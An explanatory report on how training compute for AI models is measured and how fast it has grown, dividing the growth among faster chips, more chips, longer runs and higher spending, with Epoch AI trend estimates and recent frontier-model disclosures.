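# Growth in physical compute and its part in effective compute

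## What is effective compute, and which part of it is physical?

Effective compute measures the resources behind a trained AI model. It combines the amount of arithmetic the developer's chips performed with the efficiency of the methods that turned this arithmetic into a capable model. Forecasters use it to compare models from different years and to extrapolate progress, and the AI company Anthropic has used it to decide when a new model needs safety testing. The arithmetic is the physical part. It takes chips, electricity and money, and anyone with enough information can count it. The efficiency is a ratio that researchers infer from how well models perform.

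The unit of physical compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its outputs. Training compute (C) is the total number of FLOP this takes. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster of chips.

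Algorithmic efficiency, A, expresses how little training compute a method needs to reach a given performance, relative to a base year. Effective compute, E, is the product:

E = C × A, with A = 1 in the base year.

If 2025 methods need a tenth of the FLOP that 2020 methods needed to reach a given level of performance, then A is 10 in 2025, with 2020 as the base year. A 2025 model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP then has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the amount a developer limited to 2020 methods would have needed to match it. Changing the base year multiplies every value of E by the same factor, so growth rates stay the same.

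### Where the idea came from

The multiplication goes back to Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They measured the compute needed to train an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network. By 2018 the best architecture needed 25 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. Over the same years, the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, according to an earlier OpenAI analysis. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two figures to estimate that the effective compute available to the largest experiments grew 7.5 million-fold. They split the physical growth into Moore's Law, meaning better chips, and a combined term for higher spending and more chips working in parallel.

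Their definition compares the FLOP needed to train the models of 2018 with the FLOP that would have been needed to scale up the models of 2012 to the same capabilities, with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Nobody has run this comparison. Hernandez and Brown called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest, with good reason, because the factor of 25 comes from one image task, while the factor of 300,000 describes training runs that included game-playing systems. They suspected that 25 was too low, partly because efficiency had improved faster in machine translation.

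Forecasters adopted effective compute because performance tends to improve predictably with training compute. If better methods are equivalent to a known amount of extra compute, one curve can predict the gains from both. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, reported algorithmic progress as a doubling time of effective compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* represents it as growth in "effective" parameters and data while the real quantities stay fixed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a multiplier that converts training compute into effective compute. Writing E as a product suggests that C and A change independently, but many algorithmic improvements help more in larger runs, as Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*.

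Anthropic (2023) committed to testing models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines the term more formally in a footnote. Effective compute has grown K-fold when a pretrained model improves on relevant tasks as much as it would have if the baseline's training compute had grown K-fold. The footnote also describes how to measure this as "an open research question".

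Some gains could also be counted in either factor, even though the formula separates the two. For example, faster low-level code lets the same chips perform more operations per second. Hernandez and Brown left such gains out of their efficiency figure, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu's method includes some of them. In a count of operations, they fit most naturally in C, because the chips perform more arithmetic in a given time.

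### Two ways to count the operations

Developers often keep C secret, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a large database of AI models, describes two methods in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The European Commission (2025) lists much the same pair in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, calling them the "architecture-based" and "hardware-based" approaches.

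The architecture-based method counts what the calculation requires. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training then requires a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. For each layer the backward pass computes two sets of gradients, one for the layer's parameters and one for its inputs, and each costs about as much as the forward pass. That adds 4 FLOP, so for N parameters and D training tokens:

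C ≈ 6 × N × D.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, applies this formula to the model. GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters (174.6 billion in the calculation) and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion = 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The calculation leaves out attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, because it typically accounts for less than 10% of the total.

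Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, N has to be the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calculates the training compute of Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion tokens, the total is 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would overstate the compute about thirtyfold.

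The hardware-based method counts what the machines could have done and corrects for idle capacity:

C = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Suppose a hypothetical cluster of 25,000 chips, each with a peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, runs for 90 days at 35% utilisation. The cluster's peak speed is 7.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and the run achieves 2.73 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Ninety days are 7.78 million seconds, so C is about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If utilisation could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, C could be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because of this uncertainty, Epoch prefers to count operations from the architecture when the details are available.

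Chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits, but Epoch counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 16-bit numbers. A developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits can therefore roughly double C without buying more chips.

These estimates are highly uncertain. Epoch's 90% confidence intervals extend a factor of 3 either way for its best estimates, 10 for the middling ones and about 31 for the speculative ones, which include its figure for GPT-4. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP and that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, had estimated that the Opus 4 models used 3 × 10²⁶ operations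 in an 8-bit format, on about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nesov's revised guess is 16-bit training on about half as many chips. An H100 performs about half as many operations per second in 16 bits, so the revised guess implies roughly a quarter of the original FLOP count.

When a model's architecture and hardware are both unknown, Epoch sometimes estimates its compute from how much compute models with similar benchmark scores used. These estimates can't help separate C from A, because they already assume a level of algorithmic efficiency. Epoch advises leaving them out of any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute.

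### The same quantity in dollars

Training compute is also a sum of money multiplied by what the money buys:

C = dollars × FLOP per dollar.

Suppose the invented cluster rents for $2 per chip-hour. Ninety days are 2,160 hours, so the run takes 54 million chip-hours and costs $108 million. In one hour a chip performs 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 3,600 = 3.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about 2.0 × 10¹⁷ per dollar. Multiplying by $108 million gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP again. The rental price cancels because the cost is multiplied by it and the FLOP per dollar is divided by it.

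The calculation is essentially the same when the developer owns the chips. The cost of the run is then a share of their purchase price, proportional to the fraction of their working life that the run uses. FLOP per dollar becomes price-performance (the FLOP/s that one dollar of hardware buys) multiplied by utilisation and by the chips' working life in seconds. When the run's cost is multiplied by FLOP per dollar to give C, the purchase price and working life cancel. Expressing C in terms of dollars lets us divide its growth between larger budgets and cheaper computation.

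The price of reaching a fixed capability depends on both A and the price of C, so its fall is not the same as a gain in FLOP per dollar. Hernandez and Brown cite a contest in which the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. By their measurement, better algorithms had cut the FLOP needed for that accuracy only about tenfold. Better chips, cheaper cloud services and higher utilisation also lowered the cost.

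### Which operations belong to a model?

Developers train a language model in stages, though everything so far has assumed one training run with a clear beginning and end. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training then makes it a useful assistant and, increasingly, a better reasoner. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of total training compute, according to Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind, so it hardly mattered whether a definition included post-training.

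In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model produces attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 8 FLOP per parameter for every token in an attempt, 2 to generate it and 6 to learn from it. The count rises to 10 if the method also runs the attempt through a reference copy of the model. These operations are easy to add to the compute total, but they don't have the same effect on performance as operations spent on pretraining. The Epoch and DeepMind essay gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

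Measures of effective compute can miss reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, does not depend on it. Anthropic's 2025 policy defined effective compute for pretrained models only. For lack of a better metric, it measured later improvements by time, with a new assessment after six months' worth of them.

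Synthetic data raises a different problem, because the operations that produce it happen in another model. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained partly on text written by GPT-4o, and producing synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pretraining. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Any compute an analyst omits from C is counted as a gain in A instead. If the teacher's compute is omitted, DistilBERT looks like a roughly thirtyfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, even though training both models took slightly more compute than training the teacher alone, and DistilBERT is slightly weaker.

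Rules and databases draw the line in different places:

- The Biden administration's executive order on AI, no longer in force, left out synthetic data.
- The EU's guidelines include pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A distilled model also carries the compute of the original, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).
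- Epoch leaves out synthetic data. Its descriptions of post-training differ: the essay with DeepMind describes a plain sum of pretraining and post-training, while the database documentation puts fine-tuning in a separate column.

Anthropic's figure of 10²⁶ FLOP does include post-training and reinforcement learning, according to backslashN, who relayed a clarification from McCandlish.

Nearly all published figures for C exclude experiments, failed attempts and abandoned models. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) gives a practical reason for this, since researchers seldom report compute for anything but the final run. Research compute, the total that includes the excluded work, can grow at a different rate from C. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide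 their computing power among uses, which would help outsiders see the difference.

### Converting growth rates

Authors report growth in three forms: a factor per year, a doubling time, or orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten) per year. If compute grows by a factor g each year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log g, and OOMs per year = log₁₀ g.

Growth of 4.2x a year is 0.62 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, and the doubling time is 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.623 = 5.8 months.

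| Growth per year | Doubling time (months) | OOMs per year | Months to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 12.0 | 0.30 | 39.9 |
| 4x | 6.0 | 0.60 | 19.9 |
| 4.2x | 5.8 | 0.62 | 19.3 |
| 5x | 5.2 | 0.70 | 17.2 |
| 10x | 3.6 | 1.00 | 12.0 |

Doubling times make growth rates look closer together than they are. Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 5x a year for frontier models. The doubling times at the two ends of that range differ by less than a month, but after five years compute would grow about 1,000-fold at the slower rate and about 3,100-fold at the faster one.

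Effective compute is easier to work with in orders of magnitude (OOMs), because multiplying factors means adding their logarithms. Hernandez and Brown's 300,000-fold growth in physical compute is 5.48 OOMs and their 25-fold efficiency gain is 1.40, for a total of 6.88 OOMs, or a factor of 7.5 million. Doubling times can't be added this way. If C doubled every 5.8 months and A every 12, E would double every 3.9 months.

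## How fast has the compute used to train AI models grown?

Since about 2010, the compute used to train leading AI models has grown by a factor of four to five a year. In the decades before that, it grew by a factor of roughly 1.5 a year. Analysts get these rates by estimating the training compute of many models and fitting lines to the results, so the rates depend on which models they include. The best-known early estimate of the post-2010 rate was more than twice as high.

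### A doubling every 3.4 months

That estimate appeared in OpenAI's 2018 *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. Hernandez and Brown later used its figure of 300,000-fold growth in physical compute. Amodei and Hernandez collected 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail to estimate it. They counted operations from the architecture where they could and otherwise estimated them from the chips used and the training time, aiming to be within a factor of 2 or 3. For AlexNet, which trained for five to six days on two graphics chips, the two methods agreed to within 10%.

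Training compute doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than tenfold a year, between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that plays the board game Go. OpenAI later added results going back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012.

The sample has only fifteen systems, and Amodei and Hernandez deliberately chose ones that used a lot of compute. In an appendix, they listed important results that needed little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. By their figures, AlphaGo Zero used almost 20,000 times as much compute as that paper's model.

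### Three eras

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning", a 2022 Epoch AI paper by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, covers 123 systems published between 1952 and 2022. Each system had to learn from data, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also needed some sign of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations, historical significance or use in a notable product. These signs are hard to assess for new systems, so the researchers used their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards.

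They plotted the logarithm of each system's training compute against its publication date and fitted straight lines. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on such a plot, and its slope is the growth rate in OOMs per year. To see how uncertain the slopes were, they refitted the lines to 1,000 random resamples of the data, each time multiplying every compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2. They left out five systems with unusually little compute for their time.

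| Period and group | Systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010, all systems | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0–29.3 | 1.5x |
| 2010–2022, regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3–9.0 | 4.3x |
| Late 2015–2022, large-scale | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7–17.1 | 2.3x |

The early rate is close to Moore's Law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Nineteen systems are few for estimating a trend over six decades, but the acceleration around 2010 is much larger than the uncertainty in either slope. The acceleration also doesn't depend on the exact starting year. With all systems included, the doubling time is 5.6 months measured from 2010 and 5.7 months measured from 2012, the year of AlexNet.

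After 2009, training compute grew somewhat faster for language models (doubling every 4.8 months) than for vision models (every 6.0 months). Sevilla and colleagues found no consistent trend among game-playing systems.

The large-scale group starts with AlphaGo in late 2015. Models in this group used roughly a hundred times more compute than models on the regular trend. Companies with large budgets trained them, and the group's compute appears to have grown more slowly, though from a higher starting point.

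### Is the large-scale era real?

Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large-scale systems by eye, then looked for a rule that would reproduce their selection. They settled on systems whose log compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for their contemporaries. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 and then to 0.54 expands the group from 20 systems to 26 and then 32. The group's doubling time rises only from 10.3 months to 10.7 and then 11.6, while that of the regular group stays at 6.0 months and then rises to 6.7.

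The slower growth of the large-scale group doesn't depend much on where the boundary between it and other systems lies, but it does depend on separating the two groups. If all 79 systems from 2016 to 2022 form one group, their training compute doubled every 6.7 months, compared with every 5.3 months from 2010 to 2016, and the uncertainty intervals overlap heavily. Systems that set a new record for compute also show no clear slowdown. Without AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master, their doubling time was 7.2 months before 2016 and 7.5 months afterwards. Including these two makes the later trend slower. The researchers write that they are "not confident in the distinction" between the groups.

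The AlphaGo systems also help to explain OpenAI's much faster rate. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own data to roughly the period Amodei and Hernandez had studied, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, almost the same as OpenAI's 3.4. Systems from the end of 2017 to early 2022 gave 4.5 months. A single line fitted through the whole period gives 5.7 months, slower than either part, because the later line starts about twenty times lower than the earlier one ends. Several very large game-playing runs had pulled up the end of the earlier line, and most notable systems of the next few years were much smaller.

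The 3.4-month doubling made a poor forecast. If it had continued after AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run by May 2020, when GPT-3 appeared, would have used more than 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much, according to a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov that Sevilla and colleagues cite.

### The 2024 update

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with data up to May of that year and three times as many compute estimates. It replaced the large-scale group with a simpler category, frontier models, which are those that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Models still qualify as notable through citations, record results, historical importance or wide use.

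| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6x |
| Frontier models | 2010–2024 | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7x |
| Frontier models, without AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018–2024 | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9x |
| Frontier models, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2018–2024 | 3.3x | 2.8–4.1x |
| Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5x | 7.4–12.2x |
| Ten largest language models at any time | 2020–2024 | 5.0x | 3.1–7.3x |

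For notable models, the new growth rate almost matches the one from 2022. Training compute has grown 4.4x a year since the earlier paper, but the interval runs from 1.5x to 11.8x, so these two years of data are only a weak test of the old trend.

The new definition of the frontier gives noticeably faster growth than the old one. Under the old definition, whether a model counted as frontier depended on how it compared with all its contemporaries, including the small ones, so unusually large or small models could change the result. The new definition ranks models by size, which avoids much of this problem. Epoch tried every cutoff from the largest model alone to the twenty largest and found that the growth rate stayed fairly stable.

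Frontier growth slowed, probably around 2018. Epoch compared a single straight line with two lines that meet at a break, and the two lines fitted better in every random resample. The growth rate after the break is less certain. It is 3.3x a year with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included and 4.2x without them. These two models are very high points just before the break, so including them makes growth look faster before it and slower after it. If the fit also allows compute to jump at the break, the rates rise to about 4.4x with the two models and 4.8x without them. Over five years, 3.3x a year compounds to about 390-fold growth and 4.8x to about 2,500-fold.

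Epoch prefers to leave out the two AlphaGo systems. They learned by reinforcement learning, and most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data, which made them unlike other large models of the time. This argument is weaker now that reinforcement learning is a growing part of training language models. The exclusion still makes good statistical sense, because two systems shouldn't determine the estimated growth rate for a whole field.

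The 9.5x rate for language models mostly reflects a low starting point. Language models were small in 2017 and caught up with the largest systems of any kind around 2020, when GPT-3 appeared. Since then, the ten largest have grown about 5x a year. The top models of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also grew 5x a year, and Meta's grew 7x, though these estimates have wide uncertainty intervals. Epoch summarised these trends as growth of 4 to 5x a year and recommended that range as a baseline for forecasts.

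### Extrapolating from GPT-3

Epoch AI also checked the range against two well-known models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra. The calculation starts from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in late May 2020. If compute grows by a factor g each year, a frontier model released t years later should use

C = 3 × 10²³ × gᵗ.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so t is about 2.8. At 4x a year, compute should have grown about 49-fold (4²·⁸), to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For Gemini Ultra, released in December 2023, t is about 3.5.

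| Model | Epoch's estimate (FLOP) | Predicted at 4x a year | Predicted at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.4 × 10²⁵ |

Both estimates fall between the two predictions. They imply growth of about 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 4.3x a year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra.

This agreement is limited evidence for the 4 to 5x range. Epoch's uncertainty interval for GPT-4 extends a factor of about 31 either way, which would allow annual growth anywhere from 1.3x to 15x. The 4 to 5x range also comes from data that already include these models. For a fairer test, Epoch used only models released before GPT-3. Up to then, training compute had grown 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Extrapolating those rates gives 0.8 × 10²⁵ to 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. The GPT-4 estimate lies in this range,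 but a forecaster in 2020 would have faced an eightfold uncertainty about a model less than three years away.

### The record in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Among the five largest models, compute has grown about 10,000-fold. An undated summary by Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year for the same trend and lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute grew about 4.3x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which came out in July 2025.

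If growth of 4 to 5x a year had continued from GPT-3 until December 2026, the largest runs would now use between 2.5 × 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP, or 5 to 20 times as much as Grok 4. Either growth in the largest runs has slowed since mid-2025, or there have been larger runs whose size outsiders don't know. A trend line that starts in 2020 would take a while to show a recent slowdown.

Nearly all the recent figures for individual models, including GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Grok 4, are estimates by outsiders. The estimates for Grok 4 differ widely. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* mentions suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but calls them dubious and notes other estimates closer to 10²⁶. To find models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI searches new releases, benchmark leaderboards and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a public repository. These searches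 would not find a model that a company keeps for internal use.

Developers have disclosed much less. OpenAI published GPT-3's size and training data. It has also reported the electrical power of its computing fleet, which roughly tripled each year, according to Epoch AI. That figure covers all uses of the company's chips, so it indicates how much room there is for larger training runs but not how large past runs were. Anthropic has disclosed only an upper bound, 10²⁶ FLOP, for most of its 2026 models.

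### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's earlier GPT generations each used about 100 times more training compute than the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, which came out that February. OpenAI focused instead on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. New methods for training reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, then made extra post-training far more useful. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now need only $20 million of pretraining,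 with the same amount of post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch argues that this would have taken too many experiments and too much new training data while competitors, especially Anthropic in coding, were putting OpenAI under pressure. Chips were also scarce. Another hundredfold step would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, and Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that such a run would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

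The comparison covers only the final training runs. Epoch thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. While post-training was 1% of training compute, expanding it added little to the total. But by one estimate developers could increase it tenfold every four months, so it would match pretraining after eight months, and further increases would then add substantially to the total. Epoch concluded that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It acknowledged that a lack of good pretraining data or suitable reinforcement learning tasks could prevent this, and that a return to the old trend might not last long.

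OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but the evidence on Epoch's forecast is indirect, because AI companies usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家 reports. The most suggestive evidence is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which its chief scientist published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the 13 models in that record for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Since about February 2026, the loss has fallen roughly seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger pretraining runs would produce such a drop, but so would better algorithms or data, so the record fits Epoch's forecast but doesn't confirm it.

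By contrast, Anthropic's disclosure suggests slower growth, at least at that company. Most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that the first model to use more than that was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and extrapolated that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply to backslashN, because the disclosure covers only "most" of its models.

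Even before GPT-5's successors arrived, the most capable models were using less training compute than the largest ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Growth of 5x a year over that period would have produced a 56-fold increase. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform smaller competitors, so the growth rate for the largest training runs doesn't necessarily apply to the best models.

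## How much of the growth came from better chips, and how much from more money?

Higher spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth in training compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and cheaper computation accounts for the rest. The estimates of how much cheaper computation became are based on prices and specifications for hundreds of chips, while the spending estimates are based on a few dozen training runs, whose costs outsiders had to reconstruct.

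### How much speed a dollar buys

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI measured the price-performance of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that trains most AI models. They merged two datasets into one of 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021, and divided each GPU's peak speed on 32-bit numbers, in FLOP/s, by its price. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew about 33% a year.

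Price-performance doubled every 2.07 years among 26 GPUs used in machine learning. This was faster than the overall trend, but the estimate was too uncertain (1.54 to 3.13 years) for the difference to be significant. Part of the faster growth probably came from laboratories choosing better-value chips, because the older machine-learning GPUs were middling value for their time and the newer ones were among the best. Among the GPUs that offered the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month, price-performance doubled only every 2.95 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu preferred a figure of about 2.5 years.

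This trend is slightly slower than Moore's Law, read as a doubling of speed every two years. It is far slower than Huang's law, a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that GPUs become 25 times better every five years, or about 90% a year. Neither law accounts for the chip's price. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), Huang's law also covers a few recent generations of chips and compares speeds in 16 bits with speeds in as few as 4. Chip designers can't keep halving the number of bits.

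### Precision and memory

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu used 32-bit speeds because they had the most data for them. As a check, they looked at 91 GPUs with known 16-bit speeds and found a similar doubling time of 2.3 years. But changing formats can also bring a large one-time gain that the doubling time doesn't show. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), the average chip ran about eight times faster in 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores (circuits built for multiplying matrices) than in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. That gain equals three doublings, or about seven years of progress at the 32-bit rate.

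Del Sozzo and colleagues tracked both formats across 102 Nvidia datacentre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. Performance per dollar grew 31% a year in 32-bit, close to the 2022 estimate, and 41% a year in 16-bit. Nvidia added 16-bit hardware in 2016, and the 16-bit series uses 32-bit speeds for earlier chips, so the 41% includes the one-time gain from that hardware.

Chips' peak 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, but their memory capacity and bandwidth (the rate at which data reaches the chip) doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Peak FLOP/s per dollar therefore overstates the improvement for any computation that moves a lot of data.

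### What buyers actually bought

AI chips' performance per dollar grew 49% a year after inflation from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, according to a 2026 Epoch AI study of 24 chips. The study added up the performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter and divided it by what buyers paid. A GPU that sold millions of units therefore counts for more than one that sold a few thousand, whereas a trend fitted to chip models gives them equal weight.

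Nearly all of that growth came in the second half of the period. Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent most of their money on the H100 at fairly stable prices. It then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The data cover only one change of chip generation, so 49% is a doubtful guide to long-run growth. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year.

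Because the average is weighted by purchases, it can also change when buyers switch between existing chips. The H20, a weakened chip Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules, gave about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. It made up about a tenth of spending in late 2024 and pulled the average down. Google's TPU v6e gave nearly six times as much performance per dollar as the H100, partly because Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips at their sale price, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin, but values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. The TPU v6e made up only 3% of spending at the end of 2025, so the effect on the average was small, but it would grow if buyers moved towards such chips.

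The study measures performance as peak speed multiplied by the number of bits. A chip that runs twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16 therefore gets the same score in both. Measurements of training compute count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 gets more FLOP per dollar than the study's measure shows.

| Chips | Precision | Growth in performance per dollar |
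|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% a year |
| 26 of these used in machine learning | 32-bit | 40% a year |
| Best value in each month, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 26% a year |
| Nvidia datacentre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31% a year |
| Nvidia datacentre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% a year |
| AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | Adjusted for bits | 49% a year |

All these figures use purchase prices, but many developers rent their chips. The price of a GPU-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026 as supply tightened, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). For developers renting at market prices, computation became more expensive even though the chips on sale improved.

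### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

Epoch AI estimated how much of the growth in frontier models' training compute since 2018 came from faster chips, how much from more chips and how much from longer training runs.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36–1.48x | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50–1.91x | 41% |
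| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37–1.71x | 33% |

Each factor's share is the logarithm of its growth divided by the sum of the three logarithms. For the number of chips, this is 0.228 ÷ 0.562, or 41%.

The three rates multiply to about 3.6x a year, although training compute grew 4.2x a year. Developers disclose different details about different models, so each rate comes from a slightly different sample. Among the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.2x. Utilisation may also have risen by about 1.1x a year, but Epoch AI left it out because it had estimates for only 22 models. The shares are fairly stable under other analysis choices. For example, if only the five largest models at any time count as frontier models, the share for the number of chips rises to 48%.

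In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) fitted trends to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. Speed per system grew 2.5x a year, with the number of chips and the speed per chip each growing 1.6x. Hardware costs grew 1.9x a year, so a dollar of hardware bought about 1.3x more speed each year (2.5 ÷ 1.9), in line with the chip studies.

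Speed per chip rose faster in these supercomputers than among AI chips in general, where 16-bit speed grew 1.38x a year. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to operators buying the leading chips. Those chips cost more, so part of the growth in chip speed came from higher spending.

### The split in money

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates training costs from the price of the chips, servers and networking. It assumes that this hardware loses value as newer chips improve, and charges each run for the value lost during training, plus electricity, so longer runs cost more. By this method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, although the hardware would have cost about $800 million to buy.

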